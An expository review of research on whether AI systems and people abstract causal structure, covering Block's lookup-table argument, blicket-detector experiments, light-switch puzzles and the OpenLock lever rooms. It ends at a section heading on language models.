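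A graph of success within one, two and three attempts can look like a learning curve even if the model learns nothing, because more attempts mean more chances to be lucky. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a model without extra training solved 6.8% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban at the first attempt, 9.8% within two and 12.9% within three. If every puzzle were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that learned nothing would reach 19% by the third. The puzzles surely aren't equally hard, so falling short of 19% doesn't show that the model learned nothing, but the rise isn't evidence that it learned.

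### Could a lookup table pass?

All of this assumes that a system's behaviour tells us something about how it works. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that it need not. Block imagines a machine taking an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The machine's programmers have already listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one side replies sensibly. The machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line from it. It would pass, though Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".

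Interaction does not rule out such a machine, because the list covers whatever the judge might say. The argument also doesn't depend on the machine only typing. Block argues that a being's senses could distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a given time, and the programmers could then list those as well. So no behavioural test of finite length, interactive or not, can logically exclude stored responses.

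For small puzzles, a lookup table that solves the puzzle is small enough to build. The four-test strategy for the three-lever room consists of ten decisions about what to test and 11 final answers. A system following a table with these 21 entries would explore as efficiently as possible and always name the right rule, although nothing in the table stands for "any" or "all". Even a puzzle with 40 yes-or-no tests has only about a trillion possible sequences of results, few enough to store on ordinary disks.

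The main reply comes from Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a test can exclude it for all practical purposes. His argument has two steps:

1. If the judge draws questions at random, a sample can show a general capacity. Suppose that we require a machine to be able to answer at least half of all possible questions, and that it answers three quarters of *k* random ones. The chance that a machine without the capacity would do so is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.
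2. Storing answers to half of all possible conversations takes space that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber generously allows the universe 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage. At about one bit per character of English, a table would outgrow that after some 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk.

Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also counts the time that signals need to cross such an enormous memory, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. Block had already answered that he only needed the machine to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. Both can be right, but a benchmark designer wants to know what a real system is doing, and Shieber's standard seems more useful for that.

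But Shieber's numbers depend on how much a judge can say in a minute, and a light that is either on or off conveys very little information. A designer has to get the variety elsewhere, for example by generating new rooms. If each of the three levers takes a different name from a list of 1,000, there are nearly a billion ways to name them, and a table that worked on the raw text would need about 21 billion entries. A program that first replaced the names with "first", "second" and "third" would need only 21. That replacement is a small abstraction, since it discards a surface feature. Random names can therefore catch a system that depends on names, but a system that passes may still have only a table for three levers, which adding a fourth lever would expose.

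The counting argument, which relies on the size of the universe, also rules out only pure storage. It doesn't exclude the hybrid machine Block suggested, which has a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. This hybrid is much closer to what people worry about in language models.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises a different objection to the argument. A table could be an automatically optimised version of a program that models a mind, so it is not obvious that the table lacks whatever the program had. He also notes that Block's machine needs a fixed time limit and judges who can't confer. Benchmark designers can avoid both conditions by varying the length of a session and comparing a system's behaviour across sessions.

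### Learning to experiment

Training may have taught the system a good way to search, which is more realistic than a giant table. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn this without ever acting, which was still an open question. They used networks of five variables whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each variable once to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained an agent only to imitate records of the expert.

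In those records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent acted for itself in networks where D was the main influence on E. It discovered the link, used it and earned close to the best possible reward. In another experiment, the agent received a cue about which five of ten variables mattered and correctly experimented on sets of variables that it had never seen together.

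The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features, it could solve cases where the answer was the third, as long as the examples included explanations or reasoning.

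This is good evidence against the view that a system must act during training to learn how to experiment. It is weaker evidence about whether such a system can learn to choose experiments well, because the expert in the five-variable task followed a fixed routine, which Lampinen and colleagues say wasn't the most efficient one. In the three-lever room, setting each lever once leaves four rules unresolved.

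After asking whether passive training is enough, researchers began training models to explore. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, such as twenty questions, Mastermind and Battleship. The researchers trained a model to act as it had in its quick successes rather than in its slower or failed runs, and it often improved on groups of tasks it hadn't trained on. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts with a language model that has learned about causes from text and trains it further to choose interventions in a particular system. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 still explored poorly, and that training smaller models to explore helped them.

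Jiang and colleagues' method shows how a search routine can arise. The model gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle and writes a reflection after each failure. Training credits the actions in each attempt with 60% of the reward from the next attempt and 36% of the reward from the one after. It can therefore reinforce a first attempt that fails but reveals something useful. After training on many puzzles, the model beat versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

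A system with this kind of training might explore a new lever room efficiently because it has learnt a routine, such as "try one lever, and if nothing happens, try the other two". The routine works whatever the levers are called, so it isn't tied to surface features. But the system can follow it without recognising that this room has the same structure as the last. Efficient exploration in a single room is therefore poor evidence that a system has abstracted the room's structure.

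How the number of tests changes from room to room is more informative. If every light needs a pair of levers, a system that only has the routine should average about 3.5 tests in both the first room and the tenth, while one that carries the structure over should fall towards 1.7. This comparison is less clear if the system was trained on sequences of rooms that shared a rule, because it may have learnt to assume that each room works like the last. A designer can check for that by changing the rule without warning and seeing how soon the system stops relying on the old one.

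## What have puzzles with switches and lights found?

The any-or-all lever room is a version of the blicket detector, a puzzle that Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. The detector is a machine that lights up when the right blocks, called "blickets", are on it. Nobody can identify blickets by looking. As in the lever room, the machine can follow an "any" rule or an "all" rule, which psychologists call disjunctive and conjunctive.

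Someone who has worked out a few machines that needed two blocks may expect the next one to need two as well. Psychologists call this kind of belief an overhypothesis. It is about the kind of rule that machines tend to follow, not which blocks work on a particular machine, so it can apply to a new machine with new blocks, which makes it an abstraction in the sense used here. In the three-lever room, knowing that the light needs a pair halves the average number of tests. But most experiments with blickets and lights test only whether a solver can find the rule of one machine.

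### Children at a new machine

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested 85 children aged four and five on a virtual detector. Each child first watched a video of two machines, one striped and one with polka dots. For 45 children, the video showed that one machine followed an "any" rule and the other an "all" rule. The other 40 saw results that fitted many rules. Every child then got a third machine with blocks of new shapes and colours, was told it might work like either of the first two, and played with it for as long as they liked.

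Of the children who had seen both rules, 71% tried enough combinations of blocks to settle how the new machine worked, compared with 32% of the others. Kosoy and colleagues took this to mean that knowing the possible rules made exploration more effective. But the children who had seen both rules also tried more of the seven possible combinations, about 5.4 on average compared with 3.8. By my calculation, a child who picked combinations at random would settle the rule about a third of the time with four and about two thirds of the time with five. The extra combinations could therefore account for the whole difference, so we can't tell whether these children also chose better tests. They were clearly better at naming the blickets only when the new machine followed an "any" rule.

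The children usually turned on the light within half a minute, then kept playing for two or three minutes more, so they weren't only trying to turn it on. About two thirds of them put the same blocks on in a different order, which makes no difference on this machine. They had no reason to think that order was irrelevant, and in the first lever room the rule was entirely about order. But these tests were wasted compared with the best strategy for the 11 rules that the researchers had in mind. A benchmark that scores efficiency against the designer's own list of possible rules will penalise a solver for considering rules that aren't on it.

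### Early programs and language models

A second paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), gave the same puzzle to programs that learn by trial and error. With up to 120,000 practice episodes, the programs tested blocks and then took a quiz on which ones were blickets. None did well when tested on rules that the researchers had left out of training. The programs could quickly tell an "any" machine from an "all" machine, but they couldn't work out which blocks were the blickets. The researchers concluded that the programs had mostly memorised patterns, but added that a puzzle with so few rules may not offer enough examples to generalise from.

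One program stored a separate value for every situation in a table. It learnt the task perfectly after an average of only 70 episodes. The researchers didn't test it on unseen rules because a table can't guide choices in situations it has no entry for. The program is a small, working example of the lookup table that Block imagined.

The same paper reported early results for two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM. The models read a description of the demonstrations and a full set of results from the new machine, so they didn't have to explore. When the demonstrations had shown both rules, the models usually identified the new machine's type correctly. But GPT-3 tended to name too many blickets, in one case listing the right block and six wrong ones.

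*Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVRE, a harder version in which the solver chooses its own tests. Each puzzle has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets. The solver sees four results, then gets up to ten steps to test any group of objects and say which ones it thinks are blickets. The 54 students who took part solved 98% of their puzzles. GPT-4 solved 26%, and the best program that had learnt by trial and error solved 46%.

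A much simpler program solved 84%. It kept track of every set of blickets that fitted the results so far and tested objects one at a time, choosing the one it was least sure about. A version that kept the same records but tested random groups of objects solved only 34%. Both programs drew conclusions in the same way, so the gap must come from their choice of tests.

However, every IVRE machine followed an "any" rule, and the researchers built that rule into both of these programs. IVRE therefore measures how well a solver finds the blickets under one kind of rule, but is a poor test of whether it can learn what kind of rule to expect. The scores for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced those three.

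### The bias against "all" rules

In earlier experiments, psychologists showed people results that pointed to an "all" rule. Preschool children readily accepted the rule, while adults tended to stick with an "any" rule. But the adults in those experiments only watched. Samiei and colleagues tested whether adults would do better if they could choose their own tests.

They divided 306 adults into three equal groups and gave half of each group a machine with an "all" rule. On those machines, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests. In the third group, whose members planned tests but saw the results of someone else's, only 12% did. Choosing their own tests helped, but nearly a third of the adults who did so on these machines still got the objects wrong. The table shows how many of the adults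 who chose their own tests found both the right objects and the right rule, and the results for six language models.

| Solver | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
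| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

An "all" rule is hard to find partly because, as with the levers, every test of a single object fails, so the solver has to think of trying combinations. This was harder in the experiment because people had to name the objects before learning that the rule could be "any" or "all". Someone who answered wrongly may have been able to reason about an "all" rule but never considered one.

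GPT-5 did better on "all" rules than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models lagged behind the "top" humans, but no model could have beaten that group's accuracy, because it included only people who got everything right. GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than it looks from its score of 22 out of 24, because the 24 trials were six puzzles repeated four times with the model's randomness setting at zero.

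They also conclude that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't show this, because every model chose its own tests, leaving no comparison with models given someone else's results.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models other solvers' results. Their text version of the puzzle had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The solver could put one object on the machine or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on "all" rules than on "any" rules. With eight objects, a program that always chose the most informative next step needed about 13 steps for an "all" rule and 15 for an "any" rule, so the models didn't do worse because "all" rules need more evidence.

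The researchers then gave each model the complete record of that program's tests, which left only one possible rule. Every model did better on "all" rules with this record than with one that GPT-4o had produced, so poor exploration was part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on "all" rules than on "any" rules, although the record left only one possible rule in both cases. The bias therefore affected how models interpreted evidence as well as how they collected it.

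Two of the wrong answers the researchers published show how this can happen. In one puzzle, the light needed both objects 5 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 had a record of the light turning on when object 7 was added to objects 1 to 6, which were already on the machine. It decided that object 7 was enough by itself, in effect filling a gap in the evidence with an "any" rule. In another puzzle, the light needed both objects 2 and 5, but GPT-4o wrote that object 2 alone had turned it on. That never happened, so the model had changed the evidence to fit the rule. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

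GX-Chen and colleagues also removed the bias. They asked a model to write many possible rules as short programs, automatically deleted any that contradicted the results, and told the model to choose actions that would rule out more. With enough rules at the start, the models did as well on "all" rules as on "any" rules. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the original bias as a starting belief that favoured "any" rules, which seems plausible. But their instructions also told the model to consider only rules that required either one blicket or all of them. This gave the model the overhypothesis, so the experiment shows that models could use an overhypothesis but doesn't show that they could discover one.

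### Lights that depend on other lights

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments that test how well models discover hidden rules. In one of them, Turn On Lights, there are several lights, each with its own rule, unlike a blicket machine, which has one light and one rule. All the lights start off, and the solver has up to 200 moves to get them all on at once. Each move tries to switch one light on or off, and works only if that light's hidden condition, which depends on the state of other lights, is true at that moment. Otherwise, the solver gets a failure message with no explanation. The conditions combine "and", "or" and "not", and the lights' numbers give no clue to which depends on which.

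A puzzle with three lights is enough to show the difficulty:

- Light 1 always responds.
- Light 2 responds only while light 1 is on.
- Light 3 responds only while light 2 is on and light 1 is off.

A solver can turn on light 1 and then light 2, but light 3 won't turn on. The solution is to turn light 1 off, turn on light 3, and then turn light 1 back on. A solver who never turns off a lit light will get stuck.

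The conditions need to include "not". If they used only "and" and "or", the solver could repeatedly try each unlit light and never turn any off. Every pass would light at least one more, so *n* lights would take at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 moves. For 19 lights that is 190 moves, which is within the limit, and the solver wouldn't need to learn any of the rules. Success in Turn On Lights requires only that all the lights come on, so it doesn't prove that the solver understood why they did. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports the same problem in simulated biological networks, where AI agents could repair faults that they couldn't explain.

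Xu and colleagues ran each model four times on 30 puzzles. These are some of the results:

| Solver | Average success | Solved at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 6.7% | 16.7% |

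The two columns together show that GPT-5 succeeded in about 71% of its tries on the puzzles it solved at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in about 58%. Gemini was less reliable but still had the higher average because it solved many more puzzles at least once. The researchers examined 16 puzzles that Gemini solved on some tries but not others, and attributed the mixed results to random guessing in only two. Most of the variation came from inconsistent exploration. For example, suppose that light 3 can be turned on only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. A model that turns on light 2 and then light 3, while light 1 happens to be off, may conclude that light 1 doesn't matter.

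More reasoning helped. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 7.5% of its puzzles at low reasoning effort, 16.7% at medium and 27.5% at high. Telling the models the rules helped much more, and the strongest ones then succeeded almost every time. This is the study's most useful comparison, because it shows that these models could plan a solution once they knew the rules but lacked a reliable way to find them.

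The researchers also read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs and found that a run could fail in several ways at once. In 38, the model settled on a poor strategy without testing the alternatives. In 27, it failed to use evidence it had already collected. In 13, it kept repeating moves that didn't work. Planning was the problem in only two.

Some of the memory failures may be due to the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps. This harness kept a record of the moves and results but discarded the model's earlier reasoning. At each move, the model had to reconstruct its theory of how the lights worked from the record, whereas a person could remember theirs.

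*CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) tests how models perform as a causal graph gets larger. A model has to choose the right intervention in a world of moving geometric shapes, which affect one another according to the graph. Like the placeholders in Caliper, the shapes are meant to stop the model from relying on what it has read about familiar causes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored below chance as the number of variables grew. Random guessing should score at about chance, so something probably biased the model towards wrong answers, unless many of its replies were unusable.

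GX-Chen and colleagues also found that models did worse with eight objects than with four. If a benchmark adds parts to a puzzle and changes their appearance at the same time, a lower score may reflect the difficulty of keeping track of more parts rather than a failure of abstraction. To measure transfer, a designer should first change the appearance while keeping the number of parts the same.

### Carrying the rule to new objects

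Neither IVRE nor Turn On Lights measures transfer from one puzzle to another with the same structure. IVRE uses the same kind of rule throughout, but doesn't compare solvers with and without earlier experience of it. Turn On Lights changes the conditions with every puzzle, so a solver that has understood one can reuse little in the next beyond general good habits.

GX-Chen and colleagues came closer by repeating, with models, one of the older experiments on adults and children. In the version that points to an "all" rule, the model reads a record in which two objects each fail to light the machine alone but succeed together. If the machine is reliable, this rules out an "any" rule. The same machine then appears with three new objects, A, B and C. A and B each fail alone, A and C together turn on the light, and nobody tries C alone.

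The question is whether A is a blicket. Under an "any" rule it can't be, because it didn't turn on the light by itself, so C must have turned it on. Under an "all" rule, A and C are both blickets. The new results fit either answer, so the solver must rely on what it learnt about the machine from the first set of objects. In the original experiment, four-year-olds tended to carry over the "all" rule. Adults leaned towards "any" despite the evidence, and so did most of the models.

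Unlike the exploration scores above, this test separates a kind of rule from the objects it first applied to. But the test is static, and the transfer is easy because the text says the machine is the same one. The solver doesn't have to notice that two different machines work alike, which Gick and Holyoak's participants often failed to do.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Adults understand that two things may be needed together, so their answers reflect what they expect of machines more than what they can represent, and the same could be true of the models. An interactive version could let the solver test the new objects, and researchers could then check whether it needed fewer tests than a solver new to the machine.

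## How does the OpenLock lever puzzle work, and how did people and earlier programs do?

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues built OpenLock, the virtual escape room in *Human Causal Transfer*, to find out whether someone who has worked out one room learns the next one faster because the two share a structure. They tested students and a learning program on it, and Xiang and colleagues have since tested language models.

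### The rules

The player sees a room from above, with a door and seven levers around a robot arm. Clicking a lever makes the arm push or pull it, though pulling never helps. Three or four of the levers are active, meaning they are part of the lock, and the rest never move. A black circle on the door disappears when the door unlocks.

Each attempt consists of three actions. To succeed, the player must push two levers in the right order and then push the door. Pushing a lever that is currently locked doesn't move it but still uses up an action. The room resets after the third action. The player has 30 attempts to find every order that opens the door, and the screen shows how many solutions and attempts are left.

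In a common-cause room, one special lever unlocks the other active levers, while in a common-effect room, any one of the other active levers unlocks the special lever. In both, the second correct push unlocks the door, and a room with three active levers has two solutions, while a room with four has three.

One solution doesn't reveal the structure. If the door opens after the top lever and then the left one, the top lever may unlock the other two (a common cause), or the other two may each unlock the left lever (a common effect). The right lever can be used to distinguish them, because top then right works only under a common cause, and right then left only under a common effect. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same puzzle, gives this as the reason for requiring every solution. But a player can find every solution without noticing any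 structure. Three levers allow only six ordered pairs, which fit easily into 30 attempts, so the number of attempts used is more informative than whether the player finishes.

### Two rooms, action by action

Suppose the active levers are at the top, left and right, and the left lever unlocks the other two. The player knows which levers are active and that the room has one of the two structures, but not which. The first attempt might go like this:

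1. The player pushes the top lever, which doesn't move.
2. The player pushes the left lever, which moves.
3. The player pushes the right lever, which also moves, and the black circle disappears.

No action is left to open the door, but the attempt is enough to determine how the room works. The next two attempts, left-top-door and left-right-door, both succeed.

Now suppose the room has a common effect, with the left lever as the special one. The player pushes the top lever and then the right one. Both move, but the door stays locked. If the top lever were a common cause, the door would have unlocked, so the left lever must be the one the others unlock. The sequences top-left-door and right-left-door then complete the room.

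Each room took three attempts for two solutions, though a lucky first guess would have saved an attempt. Edmonds and colleagues state that, in general, an optimal player needs at most one more attempt than there are solutions. In a four-lever room, the player may need all three actions of the first attempt to identify the special lever, and then three more attempts are enough to find the three solutions.

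### The colour of the levers

In the original experiments, the active levers were always grey and the inactive ones always white. Nobody told the players this, but they could learn it because white levers never moved. According to the software page for *OpenLock*, the positions of the levers change from room to room while the structure stays the same. The colour code also stayed the same, so "push only grey levers", a rule about a surface feature, works in every room.

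That rule cuts the number of ordered pairs to try from 42, using all seven levers, to 12, using only the four grey ones. In a four-lever room, only three pairs open the door.

| How the player searches a four-lever room | Average attempts to the first solution | Average attempts to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders of any two levers, without repeats | 10.75 | 32.25 |
| Random orders of two grey levers, without repeats | 3.25 | 9.75 |
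| Perfect reasoning about grey levers, structure unknown | 1.75 | 3.875 |
| Perfect reasoning about grey levers, structure known | 1.75 | 3.75 |

The colour rule saves a random searcher more than 22 attempts. Knowing which of the two structures applies saves a perfect reasoner an eighth of an attempt, and none before the first solution. This saving is small because OpenLock shows whether each lever moved, so one failed attempt reveals everything else about the room. People have more to gain from knowing the structure because they don't reason perfectly and may not know that only two are possible. But a solver that searches very well could understand the structure completely and still show almost no transfer on this puzzle.

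### What the students did

The 2018 experiment had 240 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in six groups of 40. The researchers excluded another 15 who never completed a room within the 30 attempts. Two baseline groups each went through five four-lever rooms, which all had a common cause for one group and a common effect for the other. The other four groups practised on six three-lever rooms and then got one four-lever room.

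| Practice: six three-lever rooms | Final four-lever room | Type of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Common cause | Congruent |
| Common effect | Common effect | Congruent |
| Common cause | Common effect | Incongruent |
| Common effect | Common cause | Incongruent |

Xiang and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that students with no practice needed an average of 20.7 attempts in a four-lever room, and 65% of them found all three solutions. Students who had practised needed 13.9 attempts, and found their first solution after 5.0 instead of 9.0. Xiang and colleagues interpret these results as people using prior knowledge of the structure from the first attempt. But the practised students had also learnt the controls and had six rooms in which to notice that white levers never move. The colour rule alone could shorten the search for a first solution by more than the four attempts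 they saved, so this comparison is poor evidence that they had learnt the structure.

The incongruent groups had as much practice as the congruent groups, with the same controls and colours, and differed only in the structure of their practice rooms. Students who would go on to different final rooms had reached about the same level by the end of practice. If practice had taught only general skills and the colour rule, congruent and incongruent training should have worked equally well.

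Congruent training worked better. In the final room, the structure practised and the structure tested interacted strongly (F(1,156) = 24.94, p < .001, where chance alone would give an F of about 1). Students with congruent training needed fewer attempts in both the common-cause room (t(78) = 2.62, p = .01) and the common-effect room (t(78) = 4.27, p < .001). The differences were about 0.6 and 0.95 standard deviations, which is large for less than 20 minutes of work. The paper's abstract mentions the benefit only for common cause, although the results show a bigger one for common effect.

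This is good evidence that people learned something specific to the structure and carried it over to a room with an extra lever. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from congruent training helping and how much from incongruent training hurting. Someone who has just solved six common-cause rooms may waste attempts looking for a lever that unlocks everything. A fairer baseline than students with no practice would be a group that practised on rooms with the same colours but neither structure, such as rooms with a single fixed order.

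Edmonds and Qi later looked at when the students improved during practice. They included only students who had found both solutions in every practice room (56 of the 80 who practised on each structure), so their results describe the more successful students. The search for the first solution became much shorter after the first room and somewhat shorter again after a later one. The search for the second solution improved significantly only after the first room. Learning to ignore white levers would greatly shorten the search for a first solution early on, so this pattern fits the colour rule at least as well as a growing grasp of structure.

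### Why was common effect harder?

Students found the common-cause and common-effect structures about equally hard with three levers, but found common-effect harder with four. By the fifth baseline room, the common-effect group needed more attempts than the common-cause group (t(78) = 2.00, p < .05), although the difference across all five rooms fell just short of significance (p = .06). The evidence from the practised groups' final rooms is much stronger (F(1,158) = 17.14, p < .001). Even students with congruent training found the common-effect room harder than either training group found the common-cause room.

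Xiang and colleagues say that humans showed no such asymmetry, based on unpractised students in a four-lever room. These students averaged 19.4 attempts for common cause and 22.0 for common effect, a difference that wasn't significant. But this comparison leaves out the practised groups, in which the difference was clearest. So a difference in a model's performance on the two structures isn't by itself a sign that it reasons unlike a person.

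*Human Causal Transfer* suggests that the difference comes from feedback. In a common-cause room, only the special lever moves at first. Once the player finds it, any other active lever unlocks the door, so the second push can't fail. In a common-effect room, three of the four active levers move at first, but only one of the remaining three then unlocks the door, so the player often doesn't learn that an attempt has failed until the second push.

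Edmonds and colleagues later described this as common effect having more ways to fail. But nine of the 12 orders of active levers fail under either structure, so a random pair has a one-in-four chance of success (1/4 × 1 for common cause and 3/4 × 1/3 for common effect). A perfect player also needs the same average number of attempts for both. The difficulty must therefore lie in how people use the feedback, which the 2018 paper proposed as speculation that needed further experiments.

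### Programs that learn by trial and error

The 2018 paper also tested DDQN, a neural network that learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its input was 16 yes-or-no values giving the position and colour of each lever, whether the door was locked, and whether it was open. It got 300 attempts per room and went through the practice rooms 100 times, so it could make up to 180,000 practice attempts, compared with at most 180 for a student. When it went through the rooms only once, it did extremely poorly in the rooms after the first.

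Even with this allowance, DDQN got worse as it trained on four-lever rooms. After practice on three-lever rooms, about 30% of its attempts in the common-cause room opened the door, whichever structure it had practised on, compared with 25% for pushing two random grey levers. In the common-effect room, 42% of attempts succeeded after congruent training and 16% after incongruent training. The researchers concluded that the program had formed no useful abstraction, although this gap looks much like the one that counts as evidence of structure in people. The percentages include repeats, so a program that found one solution and kept using it would score well.

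DDQN also had a handicap unrelated to abstraction, because its input covered only the current state of the room, with no record of the solutions it had already found. The researchers tried adding a count of these solutions, but it made no difference. They suggested programs with a proper memory as a next step.

Edmonds and colleagues tested six other programs, including DDQN's predecessor DQN, with still more practice: up to 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. They got the best results when they rewarded a program only the first time it found each solution in a room. The supplement to the conference version of *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2020) lists how many attempts the programs needed in four-lever rooms by the end of training. All the practice was congruent, and 700 means that a program never finished. These are the figures for four of them:

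| Program | Common cause, no practice | Common cause, after practice | Common effect, no practice | Common effect, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 696 | 699 | 698 | 694 |
| A2C | 27 | 30 | 30 | 657 |
| TRPO | 7 | 658 | 36 | 511 |
| PPO | 9 | 77 | 121 | 700 |

TRPO and PPO could master the puzzle. A program that knew all three solutions but couldn't remember which it had used would need 5.5 attempts on average to use all three by chance, so TRPO's 7 was close to the best possible without memory. TRPO also mastered the three-lever rooms, needing fewer than four attempts in each. Yet after that practice, it needed hundreds of attempts in four-lever rooms with the same structure. Since the programs went through the same six practice rooms 200 times, they may have learnt a separate answer for each arrangement of grey levers, which wouldn't help in a new room.

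Edmonds and colleagues report negative transfer in every case except A2C with a common cause. That exception is doubtful, because one table in the supplement shows A2C improving with practice, from 27.2 attempts to 24.7, while another shows it getting worse, from 27.2 to 30.3. The finding of negative transfer is also less general than it sounds. DQN hardly ever finished a room even without practice, so practice could hardly make it worse. MAML, a method designed to learn new tasks quickly, improved from 611 attempts to 511 in the common-cause room, although it had trained on four-lever rooms as well as three-lever ones.

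The size of the harm from practice sometimes depended on the reward scheme. When PPO also lost a little reward for each action that moved nothing, the harm disappeared in the common-cause room, where it needed 7.1 attempts without practice and 7.3 with it. Under the same scheme, practice still hurt PPO in the common-effect room. None of these programs showed convincing transfer of structure.

### A program that starts with the idea of structure

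Edmonds and colleagues also wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to learn about features and structure separately. It has two learning parts and a planner.

The first part learns which features matter. It assumes that causal actions change something and other actions don't, so for every colour, position and type of action, it counts how often that feature was involved in a change. It treats the features as independent, so the score for pushing a grey lever at the top is the product of its scores for "push", "grey" and "top". One set of counts builds up slowly over all the rooms. Another starts again in each room from a scaled-down copy of the first, so that it can adapt quickly. This part learns the surface rule because, over many rooms, "grey" should keep a high score, while the scores for different positions even out because active levers turn up everywhere.

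The second part learns which structure holds. It begins with three generic diagrams: a single chain, a common cause and a common effect. In each room, it goes through these steps:

1. It lists the possible diagrams with the right number of solutions, giving more weight to those that need few changes to match a generic diagram that has fitted earlier rooms.
2. It lists the ways of assigning the actual levers to each diagram.
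3. It removes any assignment that leaves out a solution it has already found or relies on a sequence of actions that had no effect.
4. When the room is over, it raises its belief in the generic diagrams closest to the true structure.

The planner considers only actions that could lead to an open door. It chooses the one with the highest score, which combines the two parts:

*score of an action ∝ chance that it changes something, given its features × chance that it belongs to a solution, given the likely structures and what has happened so far*

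Suppose the program has practised on common-cause rooms and finds that levers A and B, in that order, open the door of a four-lever room. The first part favours the two remaining grey levers, C and D. The second part favours a common cause, so the program is likely to try A and then C. If that fails, it removes every assignment that includes this order, and C then B becomes more likely.

Edmonds and colleagues ran the program 40 times in each condition, with 30 attempts per room, as the students had, and one pass through the rooms. Common effect was harder than common cause for both the program and the students. Congruent training helped the program in the common-effect room (p = .004) but made no significant difference in the common-cause room (p = .44), whereas the students benefited in both. An earlier version by Edmonds and Qi, tested only on three-lever rooms, needed somewhat more attempts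 than the students. It also didn't reproduce the students' significant drop in attempts when searching for the second solution, where knowing the structure should help most.

The program learnt from far less experience than the trial-and-error programs, but its designers had given it the concepts of common cause and common effect, so it only had to work out which one applied. Its success shows that a solver can use such concepts to transfer what it has learnt, but not that it can discover them. The same limit applies to the results from the models that GX-Chen and colleagues told to consider two kinds of rule.

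### What happened without each part

The supplement also reports tests in which the researchers switched off one part of the program at a time. Without the part that learns structure, the program did worse overall but still followed much the same trends as the full version in the baseline rooms. Its results in the final room hardly depended on which structure it had practised (p = .42 and .43). We should expect this from a solver that learns only which levers are worth pushing. It confirms that improvement from room to room isn't enough to show that a solver has learnt a structure, so the human experiment needed the incongruent groups.

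Without the part that learns features, the program had to try many arrangements of levers before finding one that worked. It improved slightly across the common-cause baseline rooms as it became more confident about the structure. But in the final rooms, it did best after common-cause practice even when the final room had a common effect, so in that case incongruent training beat congruent training. The researchers suggest that common-cause practice may have helped the program find a first solution sooner, which then narrowed the search for the others, but they left this for future work. The program learnt only about structure, yet it failed the comparison that should have revealed that learning. A solver that gains nothing from congruent training may therefore still have learnt the structure, but have trouble working out which levers it applies to.

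## Do language models carry structure from one lever room to the next?

In April 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported that four language models benefited from knowing about an earlier lever room only after first solving the new one, whereas people benefited from the start. They concluded that the models lack the abstract knowledge of cause and effect that people have. The delay seems real, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Knowing the structure of an OpenLock room is of very little use before the first solution, so a model that had abstracted the structure perfectly would show much the same delay. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the four models, came close to behaving as such a model would.

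### How well did the models do in a single room?

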